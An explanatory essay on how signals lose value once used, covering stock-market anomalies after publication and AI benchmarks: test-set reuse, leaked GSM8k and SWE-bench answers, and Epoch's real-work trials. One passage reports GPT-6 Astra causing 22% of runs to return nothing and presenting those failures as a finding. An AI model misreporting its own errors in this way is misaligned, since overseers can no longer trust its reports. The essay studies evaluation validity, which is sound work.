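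The 97 predictors may not be typical. *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2018) estimates the bias for 156 strategies from the original data alone. If all 156 were flukes, their measured returns would differ from one another by about as much as random error allows, and the size of that error is known. They differ by considerably more, so Chen and Zimmermann conclude that most of what researchers found was real. They estimate that the true returns were only 12% lower than the published ones (12.3% in the 2020 journal version, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points), which is far too little to account for the fall after publication.

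#### Stock markets outside the United States

Jacobs and Müller tested 241 anomalies in 39 countries between 1980 and 2015. In the US, returns fell by 62% after publication when every stock in a portfolio counted equally, and by 66% when larger companies counted for more. None of the other 38 countries showed a reliable fall.

Competition alone doesn't obviously explain why hedge funds would wipe out most of a profit in New York but not in Tokyo or London. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investing across borders keep the markets separate, and they find some support for this. Some of their calculations show profits falling in major foreign markets when they limit the comparison to the largest stocks, which funds can trade most easily, or to anomalies that had been about equally profitable in the US and abroad.

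The lack of a fall abroad doesn't show how much of the US fall was due to luck. Researchers found most of these anomalies in US data, so luck would have inflated only the original US returns, and only those would have fallen later. The level of the foreign returns is more informative. In major foreign markets, after the original studies' data ended, the anomalies still earned about two thirds of their original US returns. A pure fluke would have earned nothing there. If a real anomaly earns as much abroad as in the US, luck accounts for at most a third of the original US return. The 62% fall then leaves about 29 percentage points for other causes, close to the 32 from McLean and Pontiff's main calculation.

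That assumption matters because an anomaly may earn more in a market where fewer funds trade on it. Falck and colleagues made a similar comparison across eight foreign stock indexes. The strategies' Sharpe ratios there were 41% or 73% of the original US figures, depending on how one adjusts for the smaller number of stocks abroad.

#### How much of a fall to expect

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, point out that some decline is normal even for a real predictor. They start from the assumption that a new factor probably earns nothing, and let the data move them away from zero. Suppose that true monthly returns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4%, and that measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2%. The best guess for a factor's true return is then

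0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 80%

of its measured return. A careful reader of the original paper should expect a fall of 20% without any trading on it. Such a fall is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Jensen and colleagues apply this method to 153 factors in 93 countries and find that 82.4% have a return reliably different from zero. An earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang put the share at 35%. Much of the difference arises because Jensen and colleagues adjust returns for market risk and leave out factors that the original papers had not found significant. Jensen's co-authors Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR, a fund manager that may use such methods, but they have made the data and code public.

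The fall they observe after the original studies is somewhat larger than their model predicts. They say traders or data mining could explain the excess, but they don't choose between the two.

Most of these studies attribute between an eighth and a third of the original return to luck, though Linnainmaa and Roberts's estimate is much higher. For US stocks, trading could therefore have caused about half of the decline or more. The change in how published strategies move together is hard to explain without trading.

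### What N competing traders leave behind

Simple arithmetic shows how fast competition could use up a signal. Suppose a signal correctly indicates that a share will be worth *a* dollars more tomorrow than it costs today. Suppose also that the price goes up by λ dollars for every share that traders buy, and that all of them pay the final price. If together they buy Q shares, the edge left on each share is

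a − λQ

A trader who already plans to buy q shares considers buying one more. The extra share earns the remaining edge, a − λQ. It also raises the price of the trader's other shares, which costs λq. The trader stops when the gain equals the cost:

a − λQ = λq

If there are N traders in the same position, then Q = Nq. Solving for q gives an order of a / (λ(N + 1)) for each trader, and the edge that remains is

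a / (N + 1)

One trader leaves half of the edge in place, and nine traders leave a tenth. The fraction left doesn't depend on the price impact λ, because traders buy more shares when each purchase moves the price less. In the table, the initial edge is $1 a share, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent.

| Traders | Shares bought by each | Edge left per share | Profit of each | Profit of all together |
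|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 cents | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | 33,333 | 33 cents | $11,111 | $22,222 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20 cents | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 10 cents | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 1 cent | $10 | $990 |

Each trader's profit shrinks much faster than the edge, because newcomers reduce both the edge and the number of shares each trader buys. The nine traders would earn more in total if they limited their combined purchases to 50,000 shares, but any one of them could then gain by buying more. The signal is equally accurate in every row.

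#### Adding trading costs

If each share also costs *c* dollars to trade, traders compete only for the part of the edge above that cost. The edge that remains, before they pay the cost, is

c + (a − c) / (N + 1)

If trading costs 20 cents, nine traders leave an edge of 28 cents instead of 10. The edge never drops below 20 cents, however many traders arrive, and a signal worth less than 20 cents attracts nobody. Small, thinly traded stocks cost more to trade, so their returns should last longer, as McLean and Pontiff found.

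If the market started empty, McLean and Pontiff's average figures fit the version with costs better than the version without. After the full 26% is taken off for luck, the strategies' returns fell from 74% of their original level to 42%, so they kept 57% of what was real. In the version without costs, a single new trader would have left only 50%. With nine new traders, the observed fall requires costs equal to about half of the initial edge. If the market already had nine traders, an increase to about seventeen would produce the same fall without costs. The returns are consistent with both explanations, and part of what survived may be a payment for risk.

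#### Why some edge has to remain

Finding a signal also costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in 1980 that this cost rules out a perfectly efficient market, an argument Meng and Chen use as the starting point for their model. If prices already reflected everything anyone could learn, people who paid for research would earn nothing from it and would stop. Prices would then no longer reflect what research could reveal, and research would become profitable again. The market settles where prices are wrong by just enough for the profits from research to cover its cost.

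Suppose each trader in the table of traders has to spend $1,000 on research. Nine traders break even, and a tenth trader would lose money, so the edge stays at 10 cents. If better software cuts the cost of research to $10, 99 traders can break even and the edge falls to one cent. In general, the edge settles at about √(λF), where F is each trader's research cost, and it reaches zero only if research is free. The size of the initial opportunity doesn't appear in this expression because a larger opportunity attracts more traders.

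### AI and the half-life of a signal

Cheaper research is one way that AI could use up trading signals faster. Meng and Chen's model concentrates on another, that AI systems may lead many funds to the *same* signals. The N-trader calculation gives the edge left at one moment, while their half-life, ln 2 / (θ + δ), describes how quickly an edge shrinks over time. They write the decay caused by adoption as

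δ = Nφρa / λ

N is the number of investment institutions, and φ is the fraction of them that use AI to make predictions. Funds that only use software to place orders don't count. The similarity of the AI systems' signals is ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated signals to 1 for identical ones. Here *a* is how heavily each institution trades on its signal, and λ is again price impact. When ρ is 0, δ is also 0, however many institutions use AI.

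The division by λ is puzzling because it means that an edge lasts longer when each trade moves the price more. Meng and Chen say this term makes the decay faster in thin markets, but λ is high in a thin market, which makes δ smaller. They do check versions in which λ stays constant or rises with adoption, and the half-life still gets shorter as AI spreads.

Their main result, that signals now have a half-life of 18 months compared with five to seven years before AI, is mostly an assumption.

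| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural decay, θ | 0.012 a month | Chosen to give a half-life of 58 months before AI |
| Half-life today | 18 months | An input, attributed to the decay of new factors in 2020–2024 |
| Decay from adoption, δ | about 0.027 a month | Calculated from the two half-lives |
| Institutions using AI, φ | 70% | A calibrated estimate |
| Similarity of AI signals, ρ | 0.6 | A calibrated estimate |
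| Growth of AI terms in institutions' filings, 2013–2024 | more than 50-fold | A count of words in real documents |

Meng and Chen attribute the 58-month half-life to McLean and Pontiff, who never estimated one. McLean and Pontiff say they know of no theory about how long the decay should take or what shape it should have, and their year-by-year figures fall and then partly recover. Because δ is set to account for the full difference between 58 months and 18, the model would count any shortening as an effect of AI, even if it came from cheaper trading or worse research.

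The supporting evidence has a similar problem because it comes from simulations, which Meng and Chen tuned to match general features of real filings and fund returns. In these simulations, institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, and the returns of AI-using funds became more alike too. Meng and Chen acknowledge this limitation and propose tests that could show cause and effect. One would use changes in the price of cloud computing, which affect how many funds adopt AI but should have little direct effect on share prices. Another would compare funds that rely on analysing text with other funds, before and after the release of new language models.

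The model is still useful for working out what its assumptions imply. Meng and Chen write that each new adopter shortens the life of a signal "at an increasing rate", but in their formula each new adopter shortens it by less than the one before. With their numbers and a constant λ, the first 10% of institutions to adopt AI cut the half-life from 58 months to 44. Going from 70% to 100% adoption cuts it only from 18 months to 14. If they are right about today's level of adoption, most of the fall in half-life has already happened.

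They also describe a feedback effect that the N-trader calculation leaves out. AI systems learn from recent prices, which already include the effects of earlier AI trading. A system that estimates a signal's strength from such data finds only θ / (θ + δ) of the strength it would have without AI traders, or 31% with Meng and Chen's figures. The system would rate the signal as weak even though the pattern behind it hadn't changed.

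*Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025), a study of actual returns, finds that crowding has grown faster since 2015, alongside the growth of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that anyone can buy like a share. Its measures of crowding help identify periods when factor investing does badly, but trading on them isn't profitable, apparently because prices adjust to crowding too quickly.

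#### A proposed remedy from the Chinese market

Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, report that standard factors have lost much of their predictive power in recent years, and blame both crowding and overfitting. For example, the size factor, a bet on small companies against large ones, did badly in mainland China in early 2024. They expect language models to make crowding worse, because models trained on the finance literature tend to generate strategies it already describes, and many funds already trade on those.

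AlphaAgent, their system for finding new factors, is designed to avoid this. One language-model agent proposes an idea about the market, another turns it into a formula, and a third tests the formula on past data. The system penalises formulas that are long, that don't match the idea behind them, or that resemble known factors. It measures resemblance by representing each formula as a tree of operations and finding the largest branch that two trees share. In tests on data from 2021 to 2024, the resulting strategies beat the market after trading costs by 11.0% a year on the CSI 500, an index of 500 Chinese stocks, and by 8.74% on the S&P 500. Tang and colleagues say AlphaAgent's factors kept their predictive power while the standard ones decayed.

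They are comparing their own product with its rivals on past data. A language model's training data may also include text about some of the test years, which could help the model choose factors that happened to work. And we can't tell from a fall in predictive power how much of it came from crowding and how much from overfitting, the same question on which McLean and Pontiff disagree with Falck and colleagues.

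The originality check compares a new formula only with factors already in its library. If many funds ran AlphaAgent with the same library and similar language models, they might well arrive at the same "original" factors in the same month, and the check would miss the overlap because the other funds' new formulas would not be in the library.

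## Much-used benchmarks checked against new questions and real work

A stock market produces new data every day, so McLean and Pontiff could check 97 signals against returns that the original researchers had never seen. A benchmark gets new questions only when somebody writes them, so to find out whether its scores still predict anything, researchers have to build a second test of the same kind, or give the models real work, and compare the results with the old scores. As with the inflated exam, an equal drop for every model would leave the ranking intact. Lost predictive value shows up as much larger drops for some models than for others.

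### What repeated use can do to a test set

A test set consists of questions with known answers that developers keep out of their training data. The first score a model gets on it is reliable, apart from sampling error. But developers look at the score, change something and test again, and after many rounds their choices partly reflect chance features of those questions. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. It can inflate scores even if nobody sees the questions, because each score reveals a little about the answers.

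Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a leaderboard shows the score of every submission. A cheat who can't see the questions submits random answers over and over. Each submission scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. One that scores 51% is slightly better than chance on these questions, and one that scores 49% becomes slightly better than chance if the cheat reverses all its answers. After reversing every submission that scored below 50%, the cheat takes a majority vote on each question. With k random submissions and n questions, the vote scores about

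Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the best of many guesses inflates the score slowly, roughly in proportion to √(ln k / n). The vote inflates it faster because it uses all the earlier scores to build a better submission. Its inflation grows roughly in proportion to √(k / n), at least until the score gets high. On a public leaderboard everyone can learn from everyone else's scores, so k is the number of submissions by the whole crowd. In principle, a large crowd could ruin a test set that one developer would hardly have damaged.

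In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, such as one percentage point. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. The cheat can then rarely tell whether a submission landed above or below 50%, and so has little information about which submissions to combine by vote. A score that starts at 50% and rises by at least a point each time can change at most 50 times, however many submissions arrive. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score shown is then at most of the order of (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3), which barely grows with k. The drawback is that the leaderboard doesn't confirm a real improvement of half a point.

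### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether this had happened to ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the two most popular tests in image recognition. Models sort photographs into 1,000 categories for ImageNet and tiny pictures into ten for CIFAR-10. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and gave the label checkers the same instructions.

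Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows a selection of the models. Random features and Fisher vectors are methods from before deep neural networks became standard.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
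| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

On ImageNet, the best model's score fell from 96% to 90% by a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. That drop is equivalent to about five years of progress, but the order of the models hardly changed.

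Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. Call a model's accuracy on the original test set S, and its accuracy on the new one S′. Let D be the accuracy it would have on an endless supply of images like the original ones, and D′ the same for images like the new ones. Then

S − S′ = (S − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − S′)

The first part, the adaptivity gap, is the loss in accuracy caused by tuning on the test set. The second comes from any difference in difficulty between the old and new images. The third is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop.

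To separate the first two parts, Recht and colleagues compare models of different ages. Later models are the product of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so adaptive reuse should have inflated their scores more. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new images closely follows the formula

new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

so a lead of 10 points on the old images became a lead of about 11 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 it became a lead of about 17. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new images. They conclude that their test was simply a bit harder.

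The argument from the slope is weakened by the fact that a model with 98% accuracy has few points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features less than doubled, so the best model had the larger proportional increase in errors. But ranking models by accuracy or by error rate gives the same order, and that order held on the new test.

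Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet also gives a rough test of whether models overfit more when more researchers use a benchmark. Almost any research group could experiment on CIFAR-10, while ImageNet needed far more computing power, so researchers had probably done more tuning on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues found no sign that CIFAR-10 models had overfitted more than ImageNet models. This is weak evidence at best, because it comes from only two benchmarks, which differ in many other ways.

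The contest website Kaggle offers a cleaner test. Organisers randomly split the test data into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Contestants can submit many times, often with prize money at stake. Because the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so contestants who tune too closely to the public leaderboard should score lower on the private part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and a group that overlapped with the ImageNet team compared the two scores across more than 100 contests and found little overfitting.

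Results in practice were much better than the worst case, probably because hardly anyone behaves like the cheat with the random answers. Contestants submit models that have learned something from the training data, and a change that improves such a model's test score usually improves its performance on new data too. The models also tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra submission reveals less about the answers than an independent guess would.

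### GSM1k and leaked questions

Language models brought the danger of contamination, because the web text they train on includes copies of popular benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much this mattered for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They commissioned a new set of similar problems, GSM1k. In one of them, someone buys six shares at $40 each, and the task is to find the price at which they must sell them to make $24.

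Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model. A second group solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks and matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, 1,205 problems remained.

The comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues paid people to pick out one new problem mixed with four old ones. The participants succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models that predate GSM8k, which did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because such early models can solve very few of these problems.

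The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, and the pattern was weaker in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. If a model gets about 80% right, its scores on two tests of this size can differ by up to three points by chance. An 8-point drop in a single model is therefore unlikely to be chance, but a 2-point drop could be, unless the whole family shows it.

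Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation. A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it saw in training. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's test problems also tended to have a bigger drop. The rank correlation was 0.6, which suggests that leaked questions are one cause, though there may be others.

Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

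#### Why the best models showed no drop

Either the leading developers had cleaned their training data more carefully, or their models could now solve the problems without the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A little algebra supports them. Suppose a model can really solve a share *a* of problems, and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score on the old test is a + m(1 − a), so the drop on new questions is

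m(1 − a)

If m is 15%, a model that can solve half of the problems drops by 7.5 points, while one that can solve 95% drops by only 0.75, which is too little for a test of this size to detect. The lack of a measurable drop among the best models therefore shows that their scores were about right, but they may still have seen some of the questions before.

Leaks do more damage in the middle of the table, because they can change the ranking. If a model can solve 66% of problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it scores about 73%, ahead of a model that solves 70% without having memorised any. On ImageNet, by contrast, every model lost a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues found large drops among lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They call this evidence of Goodhart's law, and buyers who trusted the ranking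 would have chosen badly.

### Training for the test task

A rebuilt test can't detect that a developer has prepared for the *type* of question. Suppose one developer adds a million arithmetic word problems to its training data, none of them from GSM8k, and another adds none. The first developer's model will do better on both GSM8k and GSM1k because it has practised that kind of problem, so its score won't drop on the rebuilt test.

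*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared more than 50 language models on GSM8k and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on problems of the relevant type and retested them. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, so much of it had apparently come from practice that the older models had missed, rather than from better ways of building models.

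Whether such practice counts as cheating depends on what the score should predict. Someone who wants a model to do school arithmetic loses nothing if the developer has trained it on school arithmetic, but the score is then misleading as a measure of general reasoning, because two models with the same score may differ greatly on a task neither has practised.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, takes the first view in a podcast. He says that, short of outright cheating, a high score shows that a model can do tasks like those on the benchmark, and readers should be careful about assuming more. Even a secret test may not measure general ability, he adds, because a developer may by chance have bought training exercises that closely resemble it. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is more concerned about the gap between tests and reality. In 2020 he would have expected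 a model that could correctly answer half of GPQA, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, to have a much bigger effect on the economy than such models have had.

Giving every model the same practice first would make the comparison fairer, but outsiders can do this on their own only with models they can download. For most leading commercial models, they would need the developer's cooperation.

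### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

More recent checks go further than rewriting the questions. *EsoLang-Bench*, by Sharma and Chopra (2026), keeps 80 programming problems the same but has models solve them in five languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. In one of them, Shakespeare, a program reads like the script of a play. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has at least 340 times as many projects in Python as in any of the five.

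Leading models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored up to 100% in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any of the odd languages was 11% (nine of 80 problems), even when the model could run its program and correct it up to five times. Three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

The test measures how far a skill carries over to unfamiliar conditions, so the result doesn't mean that the Python scores were inflated. The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, and a good Python programmer would also struggle after one reading of the manual. The test also can't show whether the usual ranking of models is right, because the top models are tied at 100% in Python.

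Popular games often get sequels, which allow a comparison closer to GSM1k. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game from nearly a decade ago. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. The web is full of advice about this game, so Epoch's researchers also ran tests on the 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel.

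The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures need to be compared with human results. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. Their odds of winning are therefore about 3.4 times higher in the sequel, while Astra's are 2.6 times higher. Astra may have had a small advantage in the original from having read about it, but the human win rates are only estimates, so it may have had none. Prior knowledge clearly doesn't fully explain Astra's results.

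### Epoch's index and its own office work

No single benchmark covers everything a buyer might care about, so Epoch combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be close to

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test. If a developer exploits one benchmark, the others dilute the effect on C. If it trains for the typical benchmark of every kind, they don't.

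Like the overall rating on LM Arena, the index hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. By late October, Mantell and Stewart put Astra's overall score at 169 and Fable's at 166. Estimates of the same model can evidently move by two or three points, so a lead of that size is weak evidence that one model is better overall.

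#### Two rounds of real tasks

In 2026 Epoch AI began comparing the index with work its own staff do. The idea came from its earlier *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which a researcher tried to get AI agents to do his own job, but they failed all his tasks. The larger version, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

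Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Fable 5.1 each met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a human employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work they produced or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that they could take over 65% of the work. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style.

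Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on real work. Benchmark authors prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they usually compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train for the test. Only the last reason involves Goodhart's law, since the others would produce a gap even if developers ignored benchmarks.

In October, the two leading models were close on the index and tied at work. In the November round, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied at the top of the index but differed at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the grading by hand, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and that none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

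#### What so few tasks can show

If the November round had 11 tasks, as the October one did, each task counts for about nine points of the average. Two tasks on which one model met every requirement and the other met none would account for the entire gap. The 17-point gap would be significant in a standard t-test only if the task-by-task differences between the two models had a standard deviation below about 25 points. The standard deviation could be that low, but a model can easily lose 50 points on a task by misreading it, and a single attempt per task doesn't average out bad luck.

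Six models are also too few to show how well the index predicts performance on work in general. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The index may still be good for telling strong models from weak ones. In October the open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks. They also trailed the leading commercial models by six or seven months on Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity.

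If the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is real, it could mean that OpenAI trained harder for benchmarks. It could equally mean that Epoch's tasks require skills that the index gives little weight, such as graphic design and editorial judgement. Lee's figures show that an earlier Astra already owed its lead on the index to mathematics. Both explanations predict the same pair of scores, so the study doesn't show which is right.

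The Remote Labor Index is a larger test of paid work. It uses 240 freelance projects, and human graders decide whether a model's work is at least as good as the professional's. When it came out, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 16.1%. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 18 projects, too many to be luck, but Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only about five.

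The results depend heavily on which work a test includes. When Epoch AI recorded its podcast, models were close to the maximum score on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office tasks, but still far from being able to complete the freelance projects. Burnham points out that GDPval's tasks are self-contained. The model gets all the documents it needs and usually returns a single document. The freelance projects often involve drawings, video or three-dimensional models.

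A larger test reverses Epoch's order for the two newest models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, although they consider it bad at software engineering. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, 206 tasks are enough to reliably detect a gap of about six points, while 11 tasks would need a gap of more than 25. GDPx had been out for less than a month, so developers had little time to train for it. Astra's first place therefore makes it less likely that its high index score came only from practice on old benchmarks. But GDPx concentrates on fields where its makers expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. Epoch's tasks are mostly about explaining data to readers, so a model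 could legitimately come first in one test and second in the other.

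## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and developers soon routinely reported their new models' scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

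### How a problem works

The problems come from GitHub, where programmers report a fault in a project as an "issue" and submit a proposed change to the code as a "pull request". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the pull request that fixed it, and edits the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and tests that already passed and should still pass. The model gets no credit if its version fails any of them.

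All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. Many problems in the original SWE-bench of 2023 had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem, and kept the 500 that passed. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, 455 of the 500 are in the groups that take less than an hour.

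### OpenAI's audit of Verified

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. To find out whether the models' limits or flaws in the problems explained the slow progress, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the task is to change a diagram tool, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model that fixes the fault but picks another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that nobody asked for. The description of one problem in a mathematics library covers a single fault, but the original programmer fixed three at once, and the tests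 check all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the problem description. The model's written reasoning included a reference to Django adding such a setting around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score.

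OpenAI looked for leaks at other developers by having GPT-5 prompt three models about every problem. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed the answer. GPT-5.2 produced a complete fix from a fragment of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix from only a problem's ID.

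OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so we don't know how many of the 500 fixes each model had memorised. The examples also don't show where the models learned the fixes. A problem's ID contains the number of the original pull request, so Gemini could have learned the fix from Django's public history without seeing the benchmark.

### Scores above the ceiling

59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score

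(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

In February, the best model was 2.7 points below that limit. Nick Heiner of the data company Surge calls such a limit a "defect ceiling". His *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026) describes a developer that gets stuck around 80% because the remaining problems are broken.

Scores then rose above it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. By September 1, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 and at least 95% for six other models. Opus 5 solved 485 problems and missed 15. Even if all 15 misses were among the 82 flawed problems, it passed the other 67.

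Opus 5 could have remembered the fixes. But OpenAI's reviewers called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model might solve some of them honestly. For instance, it might guess the name `get_annotation` from the names of other functions in the project. The reviewers may also have been too strict. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Opus 5 scored above that too, so either some faulty problems are solvable or the model knew some of the answers.

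By September, the benchmark had also become too easy to separate the best models, with only ten problems between first place and seventh. Difficulty no longer predicted which problems the leaders would miss. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in second place, solved all 45 of the problems that take more than an hour but missed 18 of the shorter ones. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are saturated.

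### How much the leaked fixes helped

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Mythos Preview scored 13.1 points higher. Anthropic checked whether memorisation explained the lead. A Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability that the solver had memorised that fix. It looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any of the compared models appeared to have memorised the fix. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench sets and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points, so most of the lead on Verified remained.

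Anthropic used one of its own models to check another, although it also reports similar gains on private tests that are not in any model's training data. Because the check compares code, it would miss a model that had memorized how a fix works but wrote it differently.

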